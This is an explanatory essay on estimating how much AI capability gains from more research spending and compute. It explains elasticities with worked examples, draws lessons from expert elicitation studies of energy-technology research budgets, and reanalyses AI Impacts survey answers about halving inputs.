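# Forecasting AI capability gains from research spending and compute through expert elicitation

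## What is being forecast, and what an elasticity is

People who forecast AI capability from research spending try to estimate how much better AI systems would be, and by when, if a government or laboratory doubled its spending on AI research. A ministry considering a research programme needs such an estimate, as does a company deciding whether to order another data centre. Forecasters don't agree on how to produce one. Some question experts under a strict protocol, as energy researchers have done for years to estimate how a research budget will affect the price of solar power. Others extrapolate from the amount of computation that went into past systems, or fit the equations that economists use for research in general. Forecasters sometimes misunderstand each other, partly because "how much better" can mean several different things.

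### From a budget to a score

A laboratory with more money spends it mostly on researchers and on compute, meaning computation and the specialised chips, buildings and electricity it requires. Part of the compute goes into training, the long calculation that turns data into a finished model, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. Researchers also need *experimental compute* for trials, which include small models, failed models and tests of techniques that may never end up in a product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI systems can speed up their own development, cites an estimate that OpenAI put only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 into final training runs.

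Researchers and their experiments produce better algorithms. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut that amount by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

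Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is *effective compute*. A laboratory that uses four times as many operations, with algorithms three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. (This treats a better algorithm and a bigger computer as interchangeable, which is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. If so, there is no single multiplier that fits every size of model.)

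More effective compute yields more capability, meaning what a system can do. Nobody observes capability directly, so evaluators give the system a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, and record a score, usually the share of tasks solved. Money thus pays for researchers and compute, which lead to better algorithms and larger training runs. Those increase capability, which the benchmark score measures indirectly.

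Each link takes time, which matters for the "by when" half of the question. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware's account of the company's share prospectus. Suppliers can also cause delays. *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's (2026) quarterly tally of capital spending, notes that Microsoft recently cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside firms had delayed deliveries of capacity. A laboratory that doubles its budget in January may therefore see no resulting gain on a benchmark by December of that year.

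### Elasticity

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an outcome that a one percent change in an input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it is the derivative of log output with respect to log input:

ε = ∂ ln Y / ∂ ln X = (∂Y/∂X) · (X/Y)

If an input doubles and output rises 10 percent, the elasticity is ln 1.1 / ln 2, or 0.0953 / 0.693, which is about 0.14. Dividing 10 percent by 100 percent gives 0.10, which is too low, because a doubling is about 70 successive increases of one percent, and each has to raise output by about 0.14 percent for the total to reach 10 percent. An elasticity of 0.14 is small. If it stays constant, ten times the input raises output by 37 percent, and doubling the output takes about 155 times the input.

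An elasticity is constant if output is a power of the input, Y = Xᵃ. The elasticity is then the exponent a, and a plot of output against input on logarithmic axes is a straight line. Otherwise the plot is a curve and the elasticity is its slope at one point, so a forecaster who has measured it over a doubling has no particular reason to expect it to hold over a hundredfold increase.

Elasticities are convenient here because they multiply along a chain. If one percent more budget buys one percent more effective compute, and one percent more effective compute raises a score by 0.2 percent, then the elasticity of the score with respect to the budget is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and doubling the budget raises the score by about 15 percent. (Those numbers are only for illustration.) Where the chain forks, the branches add up. Effective compute is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the elasticities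 of its two factors with respect to the budget simply go together:

ε(score, budget) = ε(score, effective compute) × [ε(algorithmic efficiency, budget) + ε(training compute, budget)]

An error in any link that the branches share therefore makes the answer wrong by the same proportion. If one link has almost no effect, its whole branch can also contribute almost nothing. For example, when researchers are all waiting for chips, hiring more researchers does very little for algorithmic efficiency, no matter how valuable better algorithms would be.

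### How fast the inputs are moving

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year totals $720 to $740 billion. This spending is a loose measure of research because it covers data centres that serve customers as well as those that train models.

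Anthropic's accounts give a more direct measure of compute spending. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not disclose how this divides between uses, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of the later figure went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. He estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

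In physical terms, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold a year. Together, these rates would mean that effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. I would not rely on the exact figure, because they warn that data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce, and one estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted.

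### Trends and counterfactuals

The ministry wants to know what happens if one budget changes and the rest of the world carries on. A trend line through past benchmark scores cannot answer this, because it shows only what to expect if researchers, chips and algorithms all keep growing together as they have. The ministry needs a counterfactual, an estimate of the score in the same year at the budget it did not choose.

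The difference can be large. Suppose a laboratory's best system scores 50 percent today, the laboratory doubles its budget, and two years later its best system scores 66 percent. Comparing 66 with 50 naively gives a rise of 32 percent and an elasticity of 0.40. But suppose the laboratory would have reached 60 percent on its old budget, because rivals publish their methods and chips get cheaper. Then the extra money accounts only for the rise from 60 to 66, which is 10 percent, and the elasticity is again 0.14, about a third of the naive figure.

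The pace of a trend can also change. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, a review by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues of expert forecasts, mentions sugarcane ethanol in Brazil, whose cost began to fall much faster after 1985. A cost forecast extrapolated from the earlier years would have been too high.

A *conditional forecast* predicts an outcome assuming that a stated condition holds, for instance that a laboratory's research budget doubles next year. The budget is then the *conditioning variable*. Two such forecasts for the same date, one at each budget, give an elasticity. For example, forecasts of 60 at the old budget and 66 at the new one give the elasticity calculated above. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probability distributions from experts about a defined quantity, often by asking for a low, a middle and a high value. It suits conditional forecasts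 because the interviewer can tell the experts which budget to assume. The quantity must pass what Verdolini and colleagues call the clarity test, which requires that everyone be able to agree on its value once the date arrives. "Much better AI by 2029" fails this test, but the highest score on a named benchmark, under fixed rules, on the last day of 2029 would pass.

The quantity can be of two kinds. A *cost outcome* is the price or resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A *capability outcome* measures what a system can do, such as a benchmark score. AI research produces both. The 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 is a cost outcome, because the level of performance is fixed. A new model solving problems that no earlier model could solve is a capability outcome.

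### Three approaches

Experts know things that are not yet in any dataset, and they can consider a budget nobody has tried or allow for a break in the trend. But people who know a technology well are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Verdolini and colleagues report that the most common error is overconfidence, with ranges that are too narrow. The elicitation procedure has rules meant to reduce this, but they don't eliminate it.

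Extrapolating from compute relies on records instead of judgement. The forecaster relates past scores, or an index that combines many benchmarks, to the compute behind each model, and uses that relationship to predict what a larger training run should achieve. Simple extrapolation has had successes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recalls that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would pass the top human level in 1997. But extrapolation from compute covers only the later part of the chain from spending to capability. Somebody still has to estimate how much compute the budget will buy and how it will affect the algorithms.

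Another approach uses economic models of research. Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of research effort with the growth of algorithmic efficiency to infer the *return to research*, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. This approach comes closest to treating money as a cause, but it requires assumptions about how researchers and compute combine, and data that laboratories mostly keep private. The approaches overlap somewhat. To fill one gap in their data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using expert judgment, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

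Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of 15 specialists, most with experience in economics or forecasting, about the choice of methods. They concluded that statistical methods looked more promising and judgement could usefully supplement them. That seems a fair starting point, but the panel was considering AI forecasting in general, and a forecast for a budget outside past experience relies on judgement more than most.

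### Where they part

One disagreement is over what extra money buys. Spending grows partly because prices rise and partly because laboratories use more researchers and chips. If a laboratory doubles its budget while the prices it pays rise by a quarter, it gets 1.6 times the inputs. Those inputs may still add less than expected if a shortage of one limits the use of the others. A forecaster who thinks researchers and compute substitute easily for each other will expect much more from hiring more researchers than one who thinks every new idea needs a large experiment.

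The approaches also differ on whether an elasticity measured on costs can be applied to benchmark scores. Costs can keep halving, but a benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so its elasticity has to shrink as the score nears that ceiling, whatever happens to the underlying capability. An index without a ceiling avoids this problem, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the size of their capability elasticity depends on how they convert the index into a quantity.

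An elasticity forecast can't be fully checked, because it depends on outcomes under two budgets and only one of them happens. If the laboratory in the example doubles its spending and scores 66, we can check the forecast for the doubled budget but not the forecast of 60 for the old one. It can be hard even to establish which budget the laboratory had, because laboratories publish so little about their inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for their own research.

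## Asking experts what an energy research budget will achieve

Trend lines are as poor at isolating the effect of a research budget in energy as they are in AI. Past solar prices depended on research spending, manufacturing scale and material costs all at once. Some technologies also have little history to extrapolate from, such as carbon capture, which traps a power station's carbon dioxide and stores it underground.

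Around 2010 a loose group of researchers, among them Laura Diaz Anadon, Erin Baker, Valentina Bosetti, Gregory Nemet and Elena Verdolini, asked people who work on energy technologies what more research money would achieve. There are good reasons to ask them. Chan and Anadon, in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, point out that an engineer may know things a company will never publish. She can say that money would do more for one type of solar cell than for another, or more for a pilot plant than for basic research. Verdolini and colleagues add that the error band around a trend line mostly reflects the scatter in past data, whereas an expert's range can allow for an unprecedented breakthrough or dead end.

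Chan and Anadon also base an argument on how the US Department of Energy sets its research budgets. Staff in the office that runs a programme often estimate what it will achieve, and the office benefits if the estimate is high. Outside experts who answer the same questions under the same assumptions should be easier to trust.

Outside experts have interests too. In every area that Chan and Anadon cover, most experts recommended more money than the government was spending. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy*, a paper on the lessons of two large rounds of elicitation, compares experts' ratings of their own knowledge with how they divided a budget, and finds little sign that they favoured the sub-fields they knew best. That is mildly reassuring, but the test would not detect a solar researcher who overrates solar research as a whole, because it only compares sub-fields, such as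 different kinds of solar cell.

### The seven steps

Verdolini and colleagues describe a seven-step protocol. Researchers define the objective, choose a mode (in person, by post or online), pick the experts, structure the questions, pilot them, carry out the elicitation, and analyse and present the results.

A study's objective determines most of its later design choices. A team at Harvard wanted to advise the Department of Energy on how to divide money between technologies, so it needed numbers it could use in an economic model. A team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) was looking for radical breakthroughs, so it asked about 2050 and left out experts from industry.

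*Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* estimates that an online survey of 11 experts costs at least 40 percent less than interviewing them in person, but an interviewer can notice when somebody has misread a question. Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research institute, checked how much this matters with a joint online survey on nuclear power. Of the 60 experts who took part, 18 then met for a day and a half to discuss the results and could privately revise their answers, but very few did.

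The studies that Verdolini and colleagues review used between 3 and 163 experts, with an average of 18. These numbers would be small for an opinion poll, but the researchers are not sampling a population. Experts on a new technology have read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. Research that Verdolini and colleagues cite found that the gain in precision from each added expert shrinks quickly after the first three or four, so adding a different kind of expert is better than adding another of the same kind.

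To structure the questions, researchers have to choose the quantity, the target year, the conditions experts should assume and the form of the answer. The quantity has to pass the clarity test, and it's easy to miss that it doesn't. At the nuclear workshop, some experts turned out to count the Fukushima accident as a "major" release of radioactivity, while others reserved the word for something worse. A cost in dollars is safer, but the researchers still have to decide which cost. A ministry cares about the full cost of a kilowatt-hour, and estimating that takes knowledge of both the device and the economics around it, which one person may not have. Engineers can judge components more easily, such as the price and lifetime of an inverter (the device that turns a panel's direct current into alternating current), but they then have many more questions to answer.

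In the pilot, a few experts try out the draft and the researchers revise it. Harvard and FEEM needed three to five months to develop each protocol. Harvard's experts typically spent two to five hours on the elicitation, starting with background material on current costs, government programmes and common biases. In the postal version, they showed their recommended research budget by placing 100 poker chips on a board marked with technologies and stages of research.

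### Percentiles, probabilities and budgets

Interviewers usually elicit a probability distribution from an expert in one of two ways. They can ask for percentiles: a cost with a one in ten chance that the actual cost will be lower, a middle value, and a cost with a one in ten chance that the actual cost will be higher. Or they can name a cost, say 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and ask how likely solar power is to be at least that cheap.

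Verdolini and colleagues report that experts are more prone to overconfidence when asked for percentiles. If the interviewer instead names a cost, such as 6 cents, and asks for its probability, the expert may anchor on that figure and never consider the extremes. Chan and Anadon used percentiles, reasoning that engineers are more comfortable with dollars than with probabilities. FEEM's interviewers asked for both and let the experts revise inconsistent answers. Asking for both takes time, and only 18 percent of the studies in the review did it, while 46 percent used percentiles alone and 36 percent used probabilities alone.

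The most important conditioning variable is the public research budget. Twenty-one of the studies state one. Another five do not, so their experts had to guess future budgets and average over the possibilities, and nobody can recover an elasticity from their answers. Researchers who stated budgets set them in very different ways. UMass worked out with some of its experts how many laboratories could reasonably do the research. Harvard asked each expert to recommend a budget, then to estimate costs at half that budget, at the full budget and at ten times the budget. FEEM mostly took current European spending and raised it by 50 and 100 percent. Very few studies asked about deep cuts, so the elasticities describe the effects of extra spending and may not hold for cuts.

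### From two answers to an elasticity

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an expert's median for the cost of solar power in 2030 is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour with a research budget of $100 million a year, and 8 cents with $1 billion. The elasticity of cost with respect to the budget is

ε = ln(8/10) / ln(1,000/100) = ln 0.8 / ln 10 = −0.223 / 2.303 ≈ −0.10

It is negative because more research lowers the cost. At this elasticity, doubling the budget cuts the cost by about 6.5 percent.

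Suppose the same expert gives 7.5 cents for a budget of $10 billion. The second tenfold increase has an elasticity of ln(7.5/8) / ln 10, or about −0.03, so returns have diminished sharply. At a constant elasticity, the cost would have fallen to 6.4 cents, but returns would still have diminished in a weaker sense. The government would have paid an extra $9 billion a year to save 1.6 cents, after paying an extra $0.9 billion to save 2. Any constant elasticity of cost gives a falling return per dollar. When a paper reports diminishing returns, it is worth checking whether the elasticity itself shrinks or only the gain per dollar.

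So far this uses only medians. Ranges are harder to use, because an expert who gives one range for each budget has not said how the outcomes are related. If solar research proves difficult and the cost lands at the top of the range for the small budget, we don't know whether it would also have landed at the top for the large one. *Too early to pick winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2014) calculates the gains under two extreme assumptions. If the outcomes move together perfectly, the calculation compares the same percentile of each range. If they are independent, the larger budget leads to a higher cost in many of the simulated cases, because the larger programme was unlucky. The truth is probably in between, and the choice of assumption makes a large difference to how risky research spending looks.

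### The nuclear study

The elasticity for nuclear power comes from Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*. They combined answers from 67 experts: 25 from Harvard's elicitation in the United States, 30 from FEEM's in Europe and 12 from one at Carnegie Mellon University. All had estimated the overnight capital cost of reactors in 2030, which is the cost of building a plant if construction took no time and so incurred no interest. The 393 median estimates cover large reactors of the current and the next generation as well as small modular ones. The analysis fits a line in logarithms,

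ln(cost) = a + ε · ln(budget) + controls

so that ε is the elasticity. With the budget alone, ε is −0.0676. With controls for the expert's employer and region and for the type of reactor, it is −0.0843, which is 25 percent larger. The controls make a difference because the various kinds of expert and reactor were not spread evenly over the budgets.

The paper reads the coefficient of −0.0843 directly as a percentage and reports that cost falls 8 percent with each doubling of the budget. The exact fall is 1 − 2^(−0.0843), or about 5.7 percent.

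The experts' cost estimates depended much more on where they worked than on the research budget. The paper reports that experts from public institutions gave costs about 14 percent higher than academics did, and experts from industry 31 to 32 percent higher. (These figures are differences in logarithms read as percentages, and the exact gaps are 15 and 37 percent.) Anadon and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, licensing and permits. The American experts were more optimistic than the Europeans, who had recently watched reactor projects run over budget. At an elasticity of −0.0843, a government would have to multiply its research budget about fortyfold to lower the cost by as much as the gap between industry and academic estimates.

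No one group of experts is always more pessimistic, so analysts can't apply the same correction to every technology. *Too early to pick winners* mentions that private-sector experts were more optimistic than academics about solar power.

A stricter version of the nuclear analysis gives each expert a separate baseline, so it compares each person's answers only with their own answers at other budgets. The elasticity is then −0.0778, close to the other estimate. This version accounts for 62 percent of the variation in the answers, compared with 23 percent for the budget and controls and about 5 percent for the budget alone.

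In the same data, returns diminish in the stronger sense. With the controls in place, the budgets that experts recommended lower the logarithm of cost by 0.147 compared with smaller budgets, and ten times the recommended budgets lower it by 0.249. The tenfold increase therefore adds only 0.102, an elasticity of about −0.04, or roughly half the average. Experts were no more certain with larger budgets. The gap between their 10th and 90th percentiles averaged 58 percent of the median, about ten times the effect of doubling the budget.

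### Where three teams agreed

*Too early to pick winners* and a companion paper by Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, compare the UMass, Harvard and FEEM elicitations. Together, the teams had completed 165 surveys with at least 114 different experts, covering solar power, nuclear power, carbon capture, liquid biofuels and electricity from biomass. The researchers had to do a fair amount of conversion to make the results comparable. For example, they converted UMass's estimates for 2050 to estimates for 2030 by assuming a constant yearly rate of improvement.

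They grouped the budgets into low, medium and high, and defined the return to research as the proportional fall in cost from one level to the next:

R = (cost at the lower budget − cost at the higher budget) / cost at the lower budget

With the three teams pooled, the median return from raising the budget from low to medium is around 20 percent for most of the technologies and 40 percent for carbon capture. The teams' estimates of the return were closest for solar power and biofuels. Anadon and colleagues think this may be because companies had a lot of recent experience building solar panels and biofuel refineries. The teams agreed much less on which technology would gain most, although carbon capture ranked first or second by highest median return for both teams that covered it.

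| Rank | FEEM | Harvard | UMass | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solar | Carbon capture | Nuclear | Carbon capture |
| 2 | Biofuels | Biomass electricity | Carbon capture | Nuclear |
| 3 | Nuclear | Solar | Biomass electricity | Solar |
| 4 | Biomass electricity | Biofuels | Biofuels | Biomass electricity |
| 5 | (no carbon capture survey) | Nuclear | Solar | Biofuels |

Solar power ranks highest in FEEM's results and lowest in UMass's, while nuclear power ranks highest in UMass's and lowest in Harvard's. The authors conclude that governments should spread their research money across technologies, which seems right. But the teams meant very different things by their budget labels, which may explain part of the disagreement.

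For solar power, a "high" budget was $4,090 million a year at Harvard and $342 million at FEEM. Harvard's *medium* budget, $409 million, was already larger than FEEM's high one, and UMass stopped at $140 million, which is less than FEEM's low. Carbon capture is more extreme still. Harvard's high budget was $22,500 million and UMass's was $108 million, yet UMass's experts expected research to take about $800 per kilowatt off the cost while Harvard's expected about $200. (UMass left out demonstration plants, which are expensive, and Harvard included them.)

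This makes comparisons of percentage gains misleading. If Harvard and FEEM had both found that solar costs fall 20 percent between the medium and high budgets, they would still disagree by a factor of eight about what a given percentage increase in funding achieves. Harvard's budget rises tenfold over that step, which would give an elasticity of −0.10, while FEEM's rises by a third, which would give −0.78.

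Baker and colleagues compare labels anyway because they suspect that experts were not very sensitive to the sums, and would have given similar answers about a rise from $20 million to $40 million and a rise from $200 million to $400 million. That is a fair defence of comparing labels, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate an elasticity. A constant elasticity implies the same pattern, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether an expert thought hard about the money or just reacted to the idea of doubling it.

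Estimates of the gains also differ. In a later analysis cited by Verdolini and colleagues, Nemet and others estimated that going from a low to a high budget lowers median costs by roughly 4 percent for solar power and 1 percent for nuclear power. These reductions are far smaller than the pooled figures above.

Baker and colleagues find diminishing returns nearly everywhere, but mostly in the weaker sense that the gain per dollar falls. They suggest that each technology may have a limited stock of good ideas, which a large programme uses up, or that researchers may only be able to use so much money at once, with new ideas accumulating between funding periods. The difference matters to a ministry because, on the second explanation, it could get more from the same money by spending it over a longer period. The surveys cannot show which explanation is right, because most of them varied the budget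 but not the period.

### From elicited costs to a research portfolio

Cheaper solar panels are worth more to a country that also has cheap batteries, so a government can't choose its research programmes just by assessing each technology separately. Chan and Anadon account for this by feeding probability distributions elicited from experts into MARKAL, a detailed model of the US energy system that finds the cheapest way to meet demand over several decades.

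The analysis starts from Harvard's elicitations, which covered about 100 experts and 25 technologies in six areas. For each technology and budget, it fits a smooth curve through an expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Sets of 2030 costs are then drawn at random from these curves, with correlations between related technologies, so that a low cost for one kind of battery tends to come with a low cost for another. The MARKAL energy model is run 1,200 times on these draws. Each run's outputs include the economic surplus, which is the combined gain to consumers and producers.

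Chan and Anadon reweight the same 1,200 model runs for each possible budget instead of running the model again. If a larger solar budget makes low solar costs twice as likely, runs with low solar costs count double. They use the reweighted runs to estimate the expected surplus for 262,144 combinations of budgets, then fit a surface through the results and search it for the best way to divide any total.

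The marginal returns fall steeply as the budget grows. With a well-divided total of $2.5 billion a year, an extra dollar of yearly research funding adds about $139 to the economic surplus in 2030, compared with about $2 at $15 billion. That is still more than the dollar spent, so the best total lies above the range that the experts considered and can't be determined with this method. As the total grows, the best division favours energy storage first, then solar power, bioenergy and vehicles, and nuclear and fossil energy last.

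The model also separates the effect of research from the trend. It projects that renewable generation will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 770 in 2030 under the existing research budget of $2.1 billion, and to 810 under a recommended budget of $5.3 billion. The extra research accounts for about an eighth of the growth under the recommended budget.

These results are less solid than they look. To keep the calculation simple, Chan and Anadon used a single "representative expert" for each area, chosen because that person's estimates were close to the average, so the optimal portfolio depends on the judgement of six people. The correlations mostly came from the research team, because the experts had found questions about them too tiring. Chan and Anadon are open about both choices and present the paper mainly as a demonstration of method, so the dollar figures are best read as an illustration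 of that method.

### Whether to pool the experts

Using a representative expert is one way to avoid deciding how to combine people who disagree. Disagreement is a large part of the total uncertainty. If expert i has weight w, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the pooled distribution has mean μ, the pooled variance splits in two:

σ² = Σ w σᵢ² + Σ w (μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum measures the uncertainty that each expert reports, and the second measures the differences between experts. In most of the Harvard and FEEM surveys, the second is more than half of the total. For solar power at the high budget, it is about 80 percent of the total in Harvard's survey and 17 percent in FEEM's. FEEM's European experts may simply have agreed more. Baker and colleagues also suggest that FEEM's experts, who had to estimate the full cost of electricity directly, anchored on published figures, while Harvard's experts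 estimated components, for which fewer published figures existed.

Granger Morgan, whose 2014 article Verdolini and colleagues summarise, argues against pooling. He would show decision makers each expert's distribution so that they can see the disagreement. If one expert expects solar power to cost 4 cents and another 12, their average is 8, which neither of them believes. Pooling can also hide a small chance of something very bad that only one expert takes seriously. The table above supports him, because a minister who saw only the pooled column would put nuclear power second and never learn that Harvard's experts had put it last.

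Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, in a 1999 review, come down in favour of combining experts and find that a simple average does quite well, and is more robust than more complicated formulas. There is a practical argument on their side, since a minister with 18 curves on her desk still has to choose a budget, and will probably combine them in her head in some less careful way. There is also a statistical one. Averaging people who disagree produces a wider range, which partly corrects for their overconfidence. Some of the more elaborate formulas do the opposite, and assign zero probability to any outcome that even one expert has ruled out. (Other researchers weight experts by their answers to test questions, but good test questions about costs decades ahead are hard to find.)

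Baker and colleagues average the teams' results with equal weights, then smooth the combined distribution into a single peak. They accept that two peaks can reflect two schools of thought, such as over whether factories will make small reactors cheap, but believe overconfidence is the more common cause. They also publish each team's results next to the pooled ones, which answers much of Morgan's objection.

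The dispute matters less for an elasticity if the analyst calculates it for each expert before combining the results. Suppose the invented expert gave 10 cents and 8 cents, and a second expert puts every cost 30 percent higher, at 13 and 10.4 cents. The ratio between the two costs is the same for both experts, so the elasticity is −0.10 for both. This method removes differences over how expensive a technology is, which made up most of the disagreement in the nuclear study, and leaves differences over the effect of research spending.

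## Asking AI experts how much each input matters

Energy researchers ask experts for forecasts for a particular year, assuming a particular budget, but the best-known questions about the inputs to AI research are about the past. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, asks AI researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with, say, half the money. It first asked these questions in 2016 and repeated them in 2022 and 2023.

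### Imagining a poorer decade

AI Impacts warned respondents to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that progress in AI capabilities is "an imprecise concept" and told them to judge it as they naturally would. Each respondent answered three of five questions, picked at random.

In the funding question, respondents suppose that both universities and companies had spent only half as much on AI research for ten years, so that an average laboratory had, for example, $10 million a year instead of $20 million. They then fill in a percentage to answer "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

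Three more questions follow the same pattern. One halves researcher effort, as if there had been 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. Another halves the effort that went into making training datasets larger and easier to get. The third halves algorithmic progress itself and suggests this might mean "conceptual insights being half as frequent".

For the hardware question, respondents instead had to imagine that computing hardware had become only 5 times cheaper in ten years, when it had actually become 20 times cheaper.

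AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked these questions, in nearly the same words, of researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Of the people contacted, 738 (17 percent) responded, though each question went to only some of them. The table shows the median loss of progress in both editions.

| Change to the past decade | Answers, 2016 | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 |
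|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware 5 times cheaper, not 20 | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 59 | 50% | 50% |

With so few answers in 2016, a shift of five or ten points between the editions could easily be noise. The low figure for researcher effort looks more reliable, since that input ranked last both times.

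The 2023 edition was much larger, with responses from 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, 15 percent of those with a working email address (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Each respondent could claim $50. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents again expected the largest loss from slower falls in hardware costs. Researcher effort again ranked near the bottom, this time alongside algorithmic progress.

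Grace and colleagues take the fairly even spread across inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives most AI progress. They also found far more answers of exactly 0 and exactly 100 percent than they had expected, and suspect that some people misread the question. It would be very strange to think that halving the funding would have stopped all progress, so people who gave that answer were more likely answering a different question, such as how much progress would have remained.

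A fourth edition of the survey came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the headline results, which concern dates and risks rather than inputs. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 of them. Its researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey samples from. This is a problem for any question about inputs, since those people have the most experience of what a larger budget does at the frontier.

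### From a loss of progress to an elasticity

Suppose (the number is invented) that a respondent thinks half the funding would have meant 20 percent less progress. Progress falls to 0.8 of what it was while funding falls to 0.5, so the elasticity of progress with respect to funding is

ε = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = −0.223 / −0.693 ≈ 0.32

If that elasticity also holds for increases, doubling the funding would have produced 2^0.32, or 1.25 times as much progress.

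The same formula gives an elasticity for funding of 0.74 from the 2016 median and 0.62 from the 2022 median. For researcher effort, the elasticities are 0.51 and 0.42, and for training data they are 0.74 and 1.0. An elasticity of 1 means that progress shrinks in proportion to the input.

The elasticity for hardware needs a different denominator, because if computing becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20, a dollar buys a quarter as much of it, not half. The elasticity with respect to computing per dollar is therefore ln 0.5 / ln 0.25 = 0.50 in 2016 and ln 0.4 / ln 0.25 = 0.66 in 2022. In the 2022 answers, the cut to hardware reduced progress the most, but hardware's elasticity is well below that of training data and about the same as that of funding. The cut to hardware had the largest effect at least partly because it was larger than the cuts to the other inputs.

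Those answers of 0 and 100 percent cause problems here too. An answer of 0 gives an elasticity of zero, and an answer of 100 requires taking the logarithm of zero, which makes the elasticity infinite. A single answer of 100 therefore makes the sample's average elasticity infinite. The median avoids this problem because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Halving funding would presumably have meant fewer researchers and less work on data, so one would expect the loss to be at least as large as from halving the work on data alone. In 2022, however, the median respondent put the loss at 35 percent for funding and 50 percent for data. This isn't a strict contradiction, because different people answered the two questions and some data is free. But a forecast that used these elasticities to get from budgets to scores would differ depending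 on whether it started from funding or from the things funding pays for.

### Twenty percent less of what?

The conversion treats "progress" as a quantity that can be cut by 20 percent. AI Impacts let each respondent decide what that quantity was, and the choice matters a great deal.

Suppose that, in the invented respondent's example, the best system's benchmark score rose from 10 to 60 over the decade. If progress means the rise of 50 points, then 20 percent less progress is a rise of 40 points, to a score of 50. The elasticity of the *rise* is 0.32, but the elasticity of the *score* is ln(50/60) / ln 0.5, or 0.26.

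Now suppose the respondent was thinking of effective compute, and that it grew a thousandfold. Researchers usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where 20 percent less progress means growth of 1,000^0.8, or about 251-fold. The elasticity of effective compute with respect to funding is then ln(251/1,000) / ln 0.5, or about 2.0. If effective compute had grown a millionfold, the same answer would imply an elasticity of about 4.0.

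So a single answer of 20 percent is compatible with elasticities from about a quarter to 4, and the survey provides no way to tell which is right. Respondents probably also had different scales in mind. In the 2016 hardware question, somebody who thought progress was proportional to computing per dollar would answer 75, which the question gives as an example. Somebody who thought progress was proportional to the *logarithm* of computing per dollar, and depended on nothing else, would answer 46. The median of 50 might reflect either view mixed with doubts about how much hardware mattered.

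The formula also holds only if the elasticity is the same for cuts as for increases. AI Impacts asked only about cuts, whereas most energy teams asked about increases, which are what a ministry needs to know about when deciding whether to double a budget. People often give very different answers when a question is reversed. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task, and others for the chance that this would happen by given years. The first group's answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

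AI Impacts asked respondents about halving the entire field's funding for ten years. A change to one laboratory's next budget should have a smaller effect, because the laboratory can still read its rivals' papers and because a change that has lasted only a year has had less time to affect results.

### Compute, data and talent

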